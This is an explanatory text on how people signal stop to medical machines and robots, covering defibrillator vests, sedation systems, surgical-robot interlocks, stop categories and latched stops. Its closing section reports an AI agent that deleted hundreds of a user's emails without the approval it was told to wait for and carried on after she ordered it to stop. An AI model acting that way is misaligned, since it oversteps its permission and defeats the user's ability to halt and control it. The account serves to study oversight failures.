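There is limited evidence that such talk reduces errors. Clanahan and Awad cite research linking communication disruptions to longer operations and greater blood loss, and another study linking poor teamwork to more near misses. Difficult operations could partly explain both links, because teams also find it harder to communicate well when a patient is bleeding. The evidence from training is somewhat more direct. Practising emergencies has made teams faster at removing the robot and better at performing the critical steps, and joint training of surgeons and nurses has shortened operations. Faster work can help when a patient is bleeding, but it doesn't show that teams make fewer errors. Read-back improves the transfer of information in other medical teams, but nobody had explicitly studied it in robotic surgery when Clanahan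 and Awad wrote.

The nurse in the imaginary clinic is even more isolated than the surgeon, since she is in another room with three robots on her screen. "Error, robot 2" would leave her to work out whether the needle is in and how quickly she needs to get there. A better message would be "Chair 2: no vein found, needle not inserted, patient well and waiting for you." When she answers that she is on her way, the assistant should tell the patient, who otherwise knows only that the robot has stopped.

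## How a person signals stop, and what silence means

Before the needle step, the patient in the imaginary clinic learned that she could say "stop" or press a red button. If she faints, she can do neither. A patient who has fainted and one who is content both send the robot no signal, so its designers have to decide in advance what it should do when it receives none.

### Three ways to build a stop

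A *press to stop* machine carries on until somebody presses a button, says a word or makes a gesture. A *hold to continue* machine runs only while somebody keeps a switch pressed or stays in a certain position, like a lawnmower whose engine cuts out when the user lets go of the handle. An *answer when asked* machine prompts the person and uses the answer, or the lack of one, to decide what to do. Designers who choose prompts must also decide whether treatment goes ahead when the person doesn't answer.

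| Design | Person faints | Person panics | Person falls asleep | Person cannot speak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press to stop | Machine carries on | She may forget or miss the button | Machine carries on | She needs a button or gesture |
| Hold to continue | Machine stops when her grip loosens | She may let go, or clench and keep it running | Machine stops when her grip loosens | No difference |
| Answer when asked, silence holds treatment back | Treatment waits | Treatment waits if she fails to answer | Treatment waits, perhaps needlessly | She needs a way to answer without words |
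| Answer when asked, silence lets treatment go ahead | Treatment goes ahead | She may be treated while awake | The prompt has to wake her in time | She needs a way to answer without words |

A hold-to-continue switch can fail when a patient panics, because frightened people often tighten their grip. Hand-held controllers for industrial robots address this with a three-position switch. Light pressure lets the robot move, while letting go or squeezing hard stops it. A patient's switch could work the same way, although someone with arthritis might struggle to keep it in the middle position.

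### A vest that shocks patients who do not answer

People who have a high risk of sudden cardiac death for a few weeks or months, for example after a heart attack, can wear a cardioverter-defibrillator. This is a vest with electrodes that record the heart's rhythm and can deliver a shock. *Sudden cardiac death while waiting* describes how one such vest, the LifeVest, made by the American company Zoll and available since 2001, acts when the patient is silent. When the software detects a dangerous rhythm, the vest warns the patient by touch, sight and sound. If she is conscious, she can delay the shock by pressing a response button. If she has passed out, nobody presses the button and the vest delivers the shock, up to five times in one episode.

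The patients described in *False Alarms in Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillators* had 25 seconds to respond to an alarm for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and pumps no blood. Most had 60 seconds for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that some people stay conscious through. The warnings include a silent vibration, a loud siren and a voice telling bystanders that a shock is coming. A sleeping patient therefore has to wake up, understand the alarm and find the button within about half a minute.

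Most alarms from wearable defibrillator vests are false. *High Incidence of Inappropriate Alarms in Patients with Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillators* reports 10,653 alarms in 324 of the 456 patients in a Swiss registry, who wore the vest for two months on average. The researchers examined the 2,996 alarms that lasted 30 seconds or more and found that 111 (3.7%) were for dangerous ventricular rhythms, while 91% were for artefacts, electrical noise that the software had misclassified as a heartbeat. Patients with many alarms wore the vest for as many hours a day as the others, so the alarms do not seem to have made them take it off.

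Few false alarms end in a shock. *Protected risk stratification with the wearable cardioverter-defibrillator* describes a European registry of 781 patients, in which ten patients (1.3%) received 13 appropriate shocks and two (0.3%) received one inappropriate shock each. Another 22 patients pressed the buttons that hold off a shock, during 47 episodes. In 24 of those episodes, the patient had a sustained ventricular tachycardia but was awake. Pressing the buttons spared these patients a painful shock while they could still get help, so a press does not always mean that the alarm was wrong.

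The record was worse in the VEST trial, which tested the LifeVest after heart attacks. *Smart Wearables for Cardiac Monitoring* reports 20 appropriate shocks and nine inappropriate, with no significant reduction in deaths from abnormal rhythms. The investigators thought this might be because many participants did not wear the vest enough. The LifeVest is still on sale, as is a competitor, the ASSURE from Kestra Medical Technologies. The ASSURE was not sold in Europe when *False Alarms in Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillators* came out.

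The button on a wearable defibrillator vest works as intended only if the patient presses it. If a husband hears the siren and presses the button to spare his unconscious wife a shock, he falsely signals that she is awake. Relatives who press the button of a morphine pump for a sleeping patient defeat its protection in much the same way.

### A sedation machine that prompted patients to squeeze

Sedasys, made by the Johnson & Johnson company Ethicon, gave the sedative propofol to adults during colonoscopies and examinations of the upper gut. The machine periodically played a spoken prompt and vibrated a handset that the patient held, and she squeezed it to show that she was responsive. In *Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation (CAPS)*, Egan, who advised the manufacturer, compares this to the "shout and shake" that clinicians use to check whether someone is conscious.

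Accounts differ on what happened when the patient did not squeeze. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, reported that the machine treated this as deep sedation and interrupted the drug. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013), which is more detailed and closer to the design, says that a missing response only limited increases in the infusion rate. The machine cut the drug based on her breathing and oxygen. If her oxygen saturation fell to 92%, the first alarm level, it suspended the infusion and restarted it at a lower rate once the alarm had cleared. If she stopped breathing or her oxygen fell further, it stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it by hand.

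*An assessment of computer-assisted personalized sedation*, a small early study by Pambianco, Whitten and colleagues that Ethicon paid for, reports that the machine could never raise the dose itself. Clinicians could raise it, and a patient's silence restricted them less than it restricted the infusion. They could press a button for an extra dose to cover a painful moment, and the only limit was a 90-second wait after the previous one. The machine gave the extra dose even if the patient had not answered or had stopped breathing, although it warned the clinician when oxygen was low or breathing had stopped. In the main trial, staff used the button in 267 of 347 colonoscopies.

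That trial compared Sedasys with the usual sedatives in 1,000 patients. Among patients having a colonoscopy, oxygen fell too low in 5% of the Sedasys group and 15% of the comparison group. However, 12 of 496 Sedasys patients (2.4%) became more deeply sedated than intended, compared with five of 504 (1.0%) in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The FDA still required an anaesthesia provider to be immediately available, which weakened the case for buying a machine designed to work without one.

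Ethicon stopped marketing Sedasys in March 2016, less than three years after US approval. Mahmoud and Mason (2018), in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, blame a dosing schedule too slow for busy endoscopy units, the limit to moderate sedation, and the machine's inability to raise the dose as well as lower it. AORN (2024), the American association of operating-room nurses, points to poor sales forecasts, insurance payments and a restructuring at Johnson & Johnson. None of these explanations involves patients being harmed because they failed to squeeze. But the caution that protected silent patients also made the machine less useful to doctors, which probably contributed to its withdrawal.

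The prompt seems to have been a sound test. According to *Automated Responsiveness Monitor to Titrate Propofol Sedation*, earlier work had shown that patients stopped answering before over-sedation caused serious problems, and that the monitor was not prone to false responses.

A sedation system can also require the patient to ask for each increase, so that a patient who stays silent gets no increase. *Patient-maintained versus anaesthetist-controlled propofol sedation during elective primary lower-limb arthroplasty* describes a trial in patients having a hip or knee replacement with a spinal anaesthetic. Those who pressed a button for more propofol used 39% less of it than those whose anaesthetist chose the dose. None of them became deeply sedated, compared with six patients in the other group.

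### Letting go of the switch, or leaving the viewer

Radiotherapists sometimes ask patients to hold their breath so that a tumour in the chest stays still. Elekta's Active Breathing Coordinator enforces the hold. The patient wears a nose clip and breathes through a mouthpiece. When she has inhaled enough, a balloon valve inflates in the tube and blocks the airflow. *Implementation of single-breath-hold cone beam CT guided hypofraction radiotherapy for lung cancer* describes training in which patients could breathe again by opening the valve with a hand-held switch or by letting go of the mouthpiece. Four patients complained early on that the valve closed too soon for comfort, so some had reason to use these releases.

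Usually, the patient keeps the switch pressed during the breath hold, and releasing it opens the valve. If she faints, her hand loosens and she can breathe. If she had to press the switch to open the valve, she would depend on staff noticing that she had fainted. She is unlikely to fall asleep, since the holds are short. In *A three day coaching protocol for deep inspiration breath hold*, patients had to hold their breath for 30 seconds on each of three attempts before they could join the programme.

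Other systems need no switch because they treat movement as a stop. The one in *Effect of end expiration breath hold on target volumes* tracks the patient's body from outside and interrupts the beam if she moves out of the agreed range, even by coughing. A false stop does little harm, since she can take a breath and start another hold, and patients in that clinic typically needed eight holds per session anyway. A similar interlock on the Therac-25 might have prevented the second burst that hit the first Tyler patient as he was getting up.

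Da Vinci surgical consoles also use hold to continue. Sensors at the viewer detect the surgeon's head, and when she pulls back, her hand controls no longer move the instruments. She can then scratch her nose or turn to speak to a nurse without accidentally cutting tissue. Because the sensors detect only a head, they would still register a surgeon as present if she slumped forward against the viewer, or if she was looking at the tissue but thinking about something else. Both breath-hold systems and da Vinci consoles remain in routine use.

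### Choosing what silence should mean

The vest treats a silent patient and Sedasys held back, and both choices were right. The default should depend on which error is worse, treating wrongly or failing to treat, and on how likely each is, just as with a doubtful command. If *q* is the probability that the person needs the treatment, given that she has not answered, the machine should treat on silence when

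q × harm of failing to treat > (1 − q) × harm of treating wrongly

The condition "given that she has not answered" greatly increases *q*. At the Swiss rate, 37 of every 1,000 long alarms from the vest are dangerous rhythms and 963 are not. To use invented rates, the patient might fail to press the button in 90% of the dangerous episodes, because she is unconscious, and in 1% of the others, because she is fast asleep or cannot reach it. Silence would then follow about 33 dangerous rhythms and 10 false alarms, so *q* would rise from under 4% to more than three-quarters. This roughly fits the record of actual shocks, of which 87% were appropriate in the European registry and 69% in the VEST trial. Untreated fibrillation kills within minutes, so the vest should deliver the shock.

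With Sedasys, the same reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion. A patient who does not answer under propofol has probably had enough already. Giving her more could stop her breathing, while holding back might leave her uncomfortable for a minute.

External defibrillators in public places such as stations and offices are a harder case because it is the rescuer who may fail to respond. *Network of Automated External Defibrillators in Poland before the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* distinguishes two types that untrained people can use. A semi-automatic model analyses the heart rhythm, and the rescuer presses a button to give the shock. A fully automatic model gives the shock without a button press. The patient may die if a rescuer using a semi-automatic model freezes, while a fully automatic model may also shock a rescuer who is still touching the patient.

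A rescuer's hesitation is almost no evidence about the patient's heart, which the device has already checked, so *q* stays high and the rule favours the automatic shock. But a badly timed shock now harms the rescuer or a bystander, and the formula has to include that harm too. The choice depends on how often untrained people freeze and how often they fail to stand clear, which a simulated cardiac arrest can measure. Beckers, Fries and colleagues (2005), in *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*, tested both types of device on 236 medical students in their first week at university. Brief general instruction improved the students' performance, so some of the danger attributed to the trigger may come from lack of training.

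### The rule applied to a blood draw

Before the needle goes in, the assistant says that the robot is ready and asks the patient whether to go ahead. Under the rule, the robot should clearly wait if she does not answer, because she may have fainted, changed her mind or misheard, and waiting takes only a few seconds.

Once the needle is in, the answer is much less clear. Patients are normally quiet while the tubes fill, so silence means nothing unless the robot prompts them. Suppose it asks them to squeeze a rubber bulb at some point during the two minutes. Of 1,000 patients, perhaps five have fainted, which is close to the rate of all adverse events in the Dutch trial of the Aletta. Suppose also that 5% of the others miss the prompt because they are looking at their phones. About 55 patients then fail to squeeze, and only one in 11 of them has fainted. If the robot withdrew the needle from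 everyone who failed to squeeze, about 50 patients who hadn't fainted would need a second puncture.

A patient who faints may slide off the chair with a needle in her arm, or she may sit there safely until the nurse comes. Nobody can say with much confidence that one such faint is worse than ten extra punctures, and patients would disagree about it. With the two sides of the formula this close, it can't settle whether the trade-off is a good one.

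A second, louder prompt a few seconds later makes the decision easier. If the misses are independent, only two or three of the distracted patients will miss both prompts, along with all five who have fainted. About two in three of the patients who are still silent will then have fainted, so it becomes reasonable to end the draw. The robot should call the nurse after the first missed prompt. A hold-to-continue control would detect a faint without prompts, but it would also interrupt the draw for anyone whose hand got tired.

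No default for silence helps a patient who is awake and wants to stop but is too frightened or embarrassed to say so, because she can answer every prompt without asking to stop, and the robot will carry on.

### Stop signals in the dental chair

Dentists have long treated patients who cannot speak during treatment, and many agree a stop signal with them beforehand, usually a raised hand. In *‘Message to Dentist’*, a study of a form on which anxious children write to their dentist, every child agreed a stop signal with the dental team and signed the form. Most chose to lift or wave a hand, and some chose to click their fingers or shake their feet. In *Your Teeth, You Are in Control*, an evaluation of a programme for children with dental anxiety, a 15-year-old said he felt in control because the staff would stop if he needed them to.

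Fairly good evidence links fear to a feeling of having no control. *Improving Clinical Practice* reviews two Australian surveys. In one, of 3,937 adults, those who felt that dental treatment was uncontrollable and dangerous were more likely to be very afraid of it. In the other, a telephone survey of 1,084 adults, a sense of having no control predicted fear better than bad experiences at the dentist did. The surveys cannot show which comes first, since fear may also make people feel more helpless.

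The evidence on pain is more limited. *Psychological contributors to pain before, during, and after endodontic procedures* found two studies of root canal treatment that examined patients' desire for control, and both reported a correlation with pain after the procedure. This correlation falls well short of showing that a stop signal makes treatment hurt less.

Rotevatn, Paz and colleagues (2026), in *Use of a handheld communication tool for children and youths*, tested a more elaborate signal. *Grasp* is a soft, bean-shaped device that measures the strength of a patient's squeeze five times a second. A light squeeze produces calm music and a small bump on a screen. A harder squeeze makes the music faster, and the hardest sets off an alarm, meaning the patient needs a pause. Staff adjust the levels to each patient's grip, and the patient practises before treatment.

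The study included 121 patients aged 6 to 25 at two Norwegian clinics, about half of whom used the device. The abstract reports gains of 2.10 to 2.54 points on 10-point scales for how well patients felt they could communicate. Those figures are easy to misread. The statistical model lets the benefit shrink as a patient's initial confidence rises, so each figure applies to someone who starts at zero, which is below the bottom of the scale. For confidence that the dentist would know when to stop, the model gives

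benefit = 2.10 − 0.23 × starting score

A typical patient started at 8 and gained about a quarter of a point, while one who started at 3 gained about 1.4 points. The device seems to do little for most patients but to have a worthwhile benefit for those who doubt that anyone will notice them. This is tentative because the clinics treated the whole comparison group first and everyone knew whether they had the device.

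### Missed stops and false stops

Rotevatn and colleagues asked patients how confident they felt, but did not count how often a dentist carried on after a patient signalled, or how often the alarm sounded when nobody wanted to stop. A robot's designers need both numbers, because the robot will not notice a patient's stiff shoulders the way a dentist might.

Each kind of stop signal has a different weakness. Speech recognition has trouble with noise and short words, and a patient with a mouthpiece or mask may only be able to grunt. A raised hand is clear to a person watching, but a drape can hide it from a camera, and during a blood draw the patient has to use the free arm. A squeeze bulb works in noise and in the dark. A patient can also trigger it by clenching a fist in pain, but it is reasonable to pause then.

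Facial expression is the least suitable signal to act on alone. People grimace at an ordinary needle scratch, and some illnesses, such as Parkinson's disease, make the face less expressive. If a camera detects a grimace, the system could reasonably ask "Shall I pause?" and let the patient decide. Movement is a more useful signal because it can be dangerous whatever the patient meant by it. But the vest's thousands of artefacts show how hard it is for software to interpret signals from a body that is walking about.

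Using several signals together reduces missed stops but increases false ones. If voice and bulb each miss 5% of genuine stops, and their failures are independent, a robot that pauses for either one misses 0.25%. The failures are not fully independent, though, since a patient who has fainted can use neither signal. If each signal causes a false stop in 2% of draws, the two together cause one in about 4%.

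This is not difficult to test. Volunteers in a mock draw could receive a silent cue to signal at random moments, with a radio playing and someone talking in the next chair. The test needs many trials. If the robot catches all of 100 signals, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3%, and it would take about 300 signals without a miss to show that the rate is below 1%.

### Patients who cannot use the usual signal

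Every default for silence assumes that a person who can answer will. Disability or a language barrier can prevent a conscious patient from answering. A conscious patient whose hands are too weak to press the vest's button would receive a shock whenever a false alarm lasted long enough. For this reason, *Sudden cardiac death while waiting* stresses training patients and carefully selecting those who understand and follow the instructions.

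If a patient could not use the Sedasys handset because of hearing loss, severe arthritis or an amputation, a clinician checked whether the patient was responsive and answered the machine's prompt on the patient's behalf. In the early studies, 20 patients were sedated this way with similar results, but some of them had no impairment and were included to increase the number of patients. The main trial enrolled only people whose first language was English. Rotevatn and colleagues excluded patients who could not understand Norwegian or who had a moderate to severe intellectual disability. Researchers have mostly tested stop signals on people who did not need an adapted one.

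A patient with paralysis needs a switch that works with a movement she can make reliably, such as turning her head, blinking or blowing into a tube. Staff should test it in the position she will be in during the procedure, and test it again if she tires. Hold to continue, where the system runs only while the patient keeps a switch closed, suits some of these patients badly. Tremor can cause repeated false stops, and spasticity may keep a patient's hand closed on the switch after she has tried to let go.

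A patient with a speech impairment should always have a way to stop the robot without using her voice. A patient who speaks another language needs prompts in that language and a robot that recognises her own word for "stop". She also needs a way to signal stop without words, since people under stress often fall back on their first language or say nothing. Any interpreter present should have a pause button too. For a patient with hearing loss, a light or a vibration can replace the spoken prompt.

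Some patients have no movement they can rely on to signal stop. A member of staff then has to stay beside the chair, watch the patient's face and breathing, and hold the switch for them, which a nurse in another room cannot do.

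## What the machine does when told to stop

What the machine should do when a patient says "stop" or squeezes the bulb depends on how far the procedure has gone and whether the patient can manage without the treatment. Factories commonly stop a robot by cutting the power to every motor. If the robot already has a needle in a patient's arm for a blood draw, cutting the power could make the needle swing sideways as the robot's arm brakes, or leave it stuck in a patient who wants to get up.

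### Stop categories

Engineers classify stops using IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of industrial machines. A category 0 stop removes power from the motors immediately. A category 1 stop uses power to bring the machine to a controlled halt, then removes it. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on afterwards. Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, says designers choose among the three based on a risk assessment and the machine's function.

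Universal Robots makes robot arms that researchers also use in experimental surgery. According to its *Glossary*, each joint brakes as fast as it can in a category 0 stop, so the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path while it slows down.

In a factory, a deviation of a few millimetres seldom matters, because the main danger is that the arm will hit someone. If the arm is holding a needle in a vein, the same deviation could tear the vein. Staying on the path has a cost too, since a needle on its way in goes deeper while it slows. If it slows evenly,

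extra depth = speed × stopping time / 2

A needle that enters at 20 millimetres per second and takes a tenth of a second to stop goes 1 millimetre too deep. At 100 millimetres per second it goes 5 millimetres too deep, which could take it right through a vein. (The figures are illustrative.)

The robot may also need power after it halts. Without power, it cannot withdraw the needle, loosen the tourniquet or press gauze on the puncture. Brakes normally lock an unpowered arm in position, so a patient who faints could slide down in the chair while the needle stays where it was.

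A category 2 stop leaves the robot able to do all this, but *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor manufacturer wenglor, rules it out for shutdowns in dangerous situations. This is presumably because motors with power can start moving again if something else goes wrong. A category 1 stop is a good compromise. In wenglor's definition, the machine loses power after a delay, once it has reached a safe state. A blood-drawing robot could use that delay to take the needle out.

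For this robot, a pause could be a category 2 stop and an emergency stop a category 1 stop. It would still need a category 0 stop if its control system failed, because any powered movement might then make things worse.

### Safe states during a blood draw

The safe state is the condition in which the patient is at least risk once the machine stops. It changes several times during a blood draw, and the robot in the imaginary clinic might handle it like this:

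| Phase | Safe state | Response to "stop" | Risk if the robot only loses power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before contact | Needle covered and away from the arm | Halt, then back away | Small, unless the patient bumps into the needle |
| Tourniquet on | Tourniquet loose, needle covered and away | Loosen the tourniquet, then back away | The arm stays constricted and starts to hurt |
| Needle in | Needle out, tourniquet loose, gauze pressed on the puncture | Stop advancing, loosen the tourniquet, withdraw the needle along its path, press gauze on the puncture | The needle stays in, and the patient may pull against it |
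| Needle out | Puncture covered and no longer bleeding | Cover the needle and keep pressing until the bleeding stops or someone takes over | The pressure may drop, and the arm bleeds or bruises |

The order of steps matters when the needle is in. Phlebotomists loosen the tourniquet before they withdraw the needle, because otherwise pressure in the constricted vein would push blood out through the hole and into the surrounding tissue.

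If the patient says "stop" once the needle is out, the robot should end the procedure but keep pressing on the puncture. But she may be objecting to the pressure itself. In that case, the robot can press more lightly, and the assistant can ask her to hold the gauze with her other hand while the nurse comes in.

The robot also has to reach a safe state if the power fails. The tourniquet has to release and the needle has to withdraw, but the pad on the puncture has to stay pressed down. An air-filled tourniquet can have a valve that opens when it loses power, one spring can pull the needle back, and another can hold the pad in place.

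All of this requires the robot to detect which phase it has reached. If its sensors give conflicting readings about whether the needle has broken the skin, the robot should respond as if it has. If the skin is actually intact, the patient's arm gets a few seconds of unnecessary pressure.

### Treatments that cannot simply end

A patient who stops a blood draw loses only a test result. But a patient who depends on a ventilator can die within minutes if it stops, so stopping it is safe only if she has another way to breathe. Staff who need to change a faulty ventilator first connect a bag that they squeeze by hand. Heart-lung machines, which pump a patient's blood during some heart operations, come with a hand crank in case the motor fails. A dialysis patient can miss the rest of a session, but staff usually return the blood in the tubing to her before they disconnect the machine.

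When told to stop, these machines should switch the patient to a substitute or call someone who can provide one. If no substitute is available, they should keep running and sound an alarm.

A closed-loop device should also have separate ways to stop the automation and the treatment. Someone who wakes at 3 a.m. and distrusts her insulin pump may want it to stop adjusting her doses or to stop giving insulin altogether. In the first case, the pump can enter its fallback mode and deliver a fixed background rate that her clinician has set. In the second, it has to suspend delivery, which is safe for a short time but dangerous if she falls asleep and forgets to restart it. A single button marked "stop" would not distinguish between these two requests.

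Stopping halfway can also be dangerous when a machine is holding the patient's weight. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a draft from the company Wybe Labs, gives the example of a robot moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair. If the robot stops mid-transfer, it may cause the injury that the stop was meant to prevent. Eide and Holt argue that taking away a robot's permission to work and physically stopping it are separate decisions.

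Under the draft proposal, the robot should switch to a restricted mode, slow down and continue to a safe intermediate position, such as one where something supports the patient. It should then ask a qualified person to take over. If nobody does so within a set time, it should make a category 1 or 2 stop. It should cut power immediately only for events such as a collision or excessive force.

That last exception needs more thought, because excessive force is most likely when the robot has the patient's full weight on its arms, and cutting the power then could drop her or trap her in the air. Eide and Holt have not tested the sequence, and they give no time limits for its steps. Their main point is still sound and agrees with the international standard on emergency stops. They quote the standard as forbidding the use of an emergency stop as a substitute for other safeguards, so a robot that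 lifts people should be hard to tip over whether or not anyone presses the button.

### Interlocks on a robot that cuts out tumours

An interlock is a safeguard that prevents or ends a dangerous action when a required condition is not met. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most detailed recent examples, in a robot built to remove kidney tumours while leaving the rest of the kidney in place. One arm carries a depth camera and an electrosurgical cutting needle, and the other lifts the tumour with a suction cup.

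In this operation, healthy tissue soon hides the tumour from the surgeon. The robot is supposed to leave 6 millimetres of healthy tissue around the tumour, because cutting into the tumour can leave cancer behind or spread it. Before each cut, the robot photographs the kidney's surface. A neural network trained on simulated operations on that patient's kidney estimates where the tumour lies underneath, and the software then plans a cut about 3 millimetres further in.

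An assistant can unplug the cutting needle or use a hand-held panel to switch off external control of the robot's arms, which then ignore commands but keep holding the tools still. A supervisor at a computer can end the program that controls the arms, and they begin a controlled stop within 2 to 8 milliseconds. Speed limits apply throughout. The supervisor must also approve every planned cut on a screen before the arm moves, and if she rejects it, the robot takes a new image. Kilmer and colleagues regard this approval as the main protection against an unintended cut.

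In the first layer, the arms stay still and the needle's current can be cut separately, so a power cut is often unnecessary. If the arms lost power while the suction cup was pulling on the kidney, they could jolt the kidney.

But that separation has a drawback. The unit that powers the needle cannot take commands from the robot's software, so someone switches it on by hand. If the supervisor halts the arms during a cut, the needle stops moving but presumably stays live until the assistant unplugs it, and it could burn deeper into one spot. In a clinical version, a single control should switch off the current and then immediately stop the motion.

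Kilmer and colleagues tested the robot on kidneys cast from four patients' scans in hydrogel, a water-based material that conducts electricity. In eight operations comprising 77 cuts, the robot removed every tumour without cutting into it. But hydrogel does not bleed. In a real operation of this kind, surgeons usually clamp the kidney's blood supply, so a robot that stopped halfway would leave the organ without blood while the team worked out what to do. The hydrogel tests could not measure how well the four layers work under that time pressure.

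### How much time a person has

Kilmer and colleagues limit the needle to 2 millimetres per second while it is cutting, and point out that this gives the supervisor about 3 seconds to react before the needle crosses a 6-millimetre margin. The robot moves faster when it is not touching tissue. If the needle crossed the same margin at those higher speeds, for example because the software had misjudged where the tissue began, the time would shrink quickly:

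| Phase | Speed limit | Time to cross 6 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting, or moving inside tissue | 2 mm/s | 3 s |
| Near tissue without touching it | 5 mm/s | 1.2 s |
| Moving freely | 60 mm/s | 0.1 s |

A person can prevent the injury only if

distance / speed > time to notice + time to respond + time for the machine to halt

Someone waiting for a light to flash can press a button in about a quarter of a second. A supervisor watching an operation takes longer because she does not know what will go wrong or when. Suppose she needs 1 second to notice a problem and 0.7 seconds to respond, and the arm needs 0.1 seconds to halt. The total of 1.8 seconds leaves time to spare at the cutting speed, but is too long at 5 millimetres per second and far too long at 60.

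Designers can also calculate a speed limit from the stopping time and the distance allowed. If the needle takes a total of 1.8 seconds to stop and must travel no more than 6 millimetres in that time, it should move no faster than 3.3 millimetres per second.

Six millimetres is a generous assumption, because the robot's cuts wandered and the margin averaged 2.2 millimetres at its narrowest. Even at the slowest speed, a needle that turned straight towards the tumour there would reach it in 1.1 seconds. Most cuts run alongside the tumour, so the supervisor usually has longer than this.

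Having time to react does not help a supervisor who cannot see the problem. Kilmer and colleagues also tried a simpler version of the robot that took one image at the start and assumed that the tumour would keep its shape. In three of four supervised attempts, it cut into the tumour. The supervisor stopped the fourth because the needle had come too close to the suction cup. She could see the two tools getting close, but the tumour was under healthy tissue, which probably explains why she stopped only that attempt.

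Only automatic protection can work when harm would arrive faster than a person can respond, when nobody could see it coming, or when the supervisor is looking elsewhere. The Therac-25 radiation overdoses are an example of the first two. If the nurse in the imaginary clinic watches her three robots in turn for ten seconds each, each one may go unwatched for 20 seconds. She can still help a patient who feels unwell, but she cannot be relied on to stop a needle from going too deep.

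None of the four layers on the kidney robot measures the distance between the needle and the tumour during a cut. The software could enforce a minimum distance, but it would depend on the network's estimate of where the tumour is, and the centre of that estimate was off by about 2 millimetres on average. A limit set 2 millimetres from the estimated edge might therefore let the needle touch the tumour, while a much wider limit would keep interrupting good cuts.

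### Why people avoid the emergency stop

A person may prefer not to stop a machine even when she has time. An emergency stop immediately halts hazardous motion or energy and lasts until someone deliberately resets it, so it is harder to undo than a pause.

In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) argues that people need an option between shutting a system down and letting it carry on. He calls this intervenability. For example, the driver of a self-parking car might hold it still while children walk past and then let it finish parking. The system stays active in the background, ready to resume.

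Herrmann thinks people avoid the emergency stop because it can cause an expensive interruption and a slow restart, so they let the process run or find an unofficial workaround. He offers this as an observation, without measurements, but it is plausible. If pressing the red button means a second puncture and a fifteen-minute restart with a full waiting room, a nurse who is only slightly worried will probably wait a little longer. She would have no reason to wait if a pause took only ten seconds.

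The kidney robot's record fits this explanation. During the eight successful operations, the supervisor rejected a planned cut and asked for a new one 20 times, mostly because the estimated anatomy did not match what she could see. She never used the emergency halt in those operations. She used it once on the simpler version, and that ended the trial. This is weak evidence that people avoid the emergency halt, because she may have had no reason to use it in the successful operations. It does show that people will often use a check that causes little disruption.

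A machine also needs a suitable way to end a pause. Herrmann describes truck drivers who switch off an automatic braking system because it reacts to cars joining the motorway, and then forget to switch it back on. He proposes that the interruption end automatically after a set time, with a signal to the driver. This would suit an insulin pump, since a wearer who suspends delivery and falls asleep needs delivery to restart. But if a patient has paused a blood draw because she objects to it, the robot must never resume just because a timer has run out.

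Pausing should therefore be easy, but resuming should take some thought. On the Therac-25 it took a single keypress, which became a habit.

### A stop that stays in force

*RoboAssist* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot that fetches and hands over surgical instruments. The researchers tested it in simulated surgery. The robot has three layers of protection. It slows as it approaches the area around the surgeon and stops at the boundary. During a handover, a vision-language model (software that interprets images and text) checks whether anyone comes too close and, if so, makes the robot back away. Independent software also monitors the robot's joints for excessive force, excessive speed and repeated shaking.

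The handover resumes by itself once the model judges that it is safe. A force or joint fault triggers a latched stop, which stays in force after the cause has gone:

stopped now = fault now OR (stopped before AND no recovery signal)

Suppose the robot's hand pushes against the surgeon's arm with a force above the limit, so the robot stops. When the surgeon pulls her arm away, the force returns to normal, but the latch keeps the robot stopped until a person sends the recovery signal. Without the latch, the robot would start moving again as soon as the force returned to normal. If someone sends the recovery signal while the hand is still pushing, the fault term keeps the robot stopped.

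The independent software can overrule the other two layers, and it reacts much faster than the vision-language model. On average, the robot reacted 20 milliseconds after the force limit was exceeded, whereas the model took 4.8 seconds to respond to a hazard it could see. Jia and colleagues warn that the two times are not strictly comparable because they are measured from different events. But a 4.8-second delay would be too long for the kidney robot, because its needle would travel almost 10 millimetres in that time even at its cutting speed. Force sensing, however, detects a collision only after contact.

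In five tests with hazards outside the cameras' view, the robot protected people every time when the independent software was on, and in 40% of tests when it was off. Five successes in five tests are encouraging, but they are also consistent with a true failure rate as high as 45% (again the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

Clearing the latch should not by itself restart the robot. In factories, resetting an emergency stop normally only permits a restart, and someone has to give a separate start command. RoboAssist's published procedure does not include that command. Once the safety software allows movement again, the robot can begin the next task on its list if the conditions for that task are met. That may be acceptable for fetching gauze, but much less so for inserting a needle.

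Those conditions are still a useful starting point. When the surgeon changes her request, RoboAssist rechecks what it is holding, where it is and whether the things it needs are free, because any of these may have changed. Jia and colleagues describe these checks for changes of plan, but the same reasoning applies after a stop.

Before the blood-drawing robot resumes, a member of staff should find out why it stopped, check that the patient is well, and make sure she has agreed to go on. The robot then has to scan the arm again, since she has probably moved. If the needle has left the skin, the robot needs a new sterile one. A half-filled tube may be useless, because some tubes contain a measured amount of additive that has to match the volume of blood. The tourniquet has to be loose during the wait, and the robot should tighten it again only when everything else is ready.

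### When "stop" is only a message

Everything so far assumes that the stop command reaches the machine. When a person gives it to an AI assistant, it may not.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described losing control of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that carries out tasks on a computer. She had asked it to look through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. It began deleting messages, and continued after she used her phone to tell it to stop. She wrote that she "had to RUN" to her computer, in a post reproduced by Willison (2026). She ended the agent's processes there, but it had already deleted or archived hundreds of emails, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*.

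Two safeguards had failed. One was the order to wait for approval, which was part of the conversation. An agent can hold only a limited amount of text at a time, and Yue explained that her inbox was so large that the software had to condense the earlier conversation and lost the order in the process. The arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

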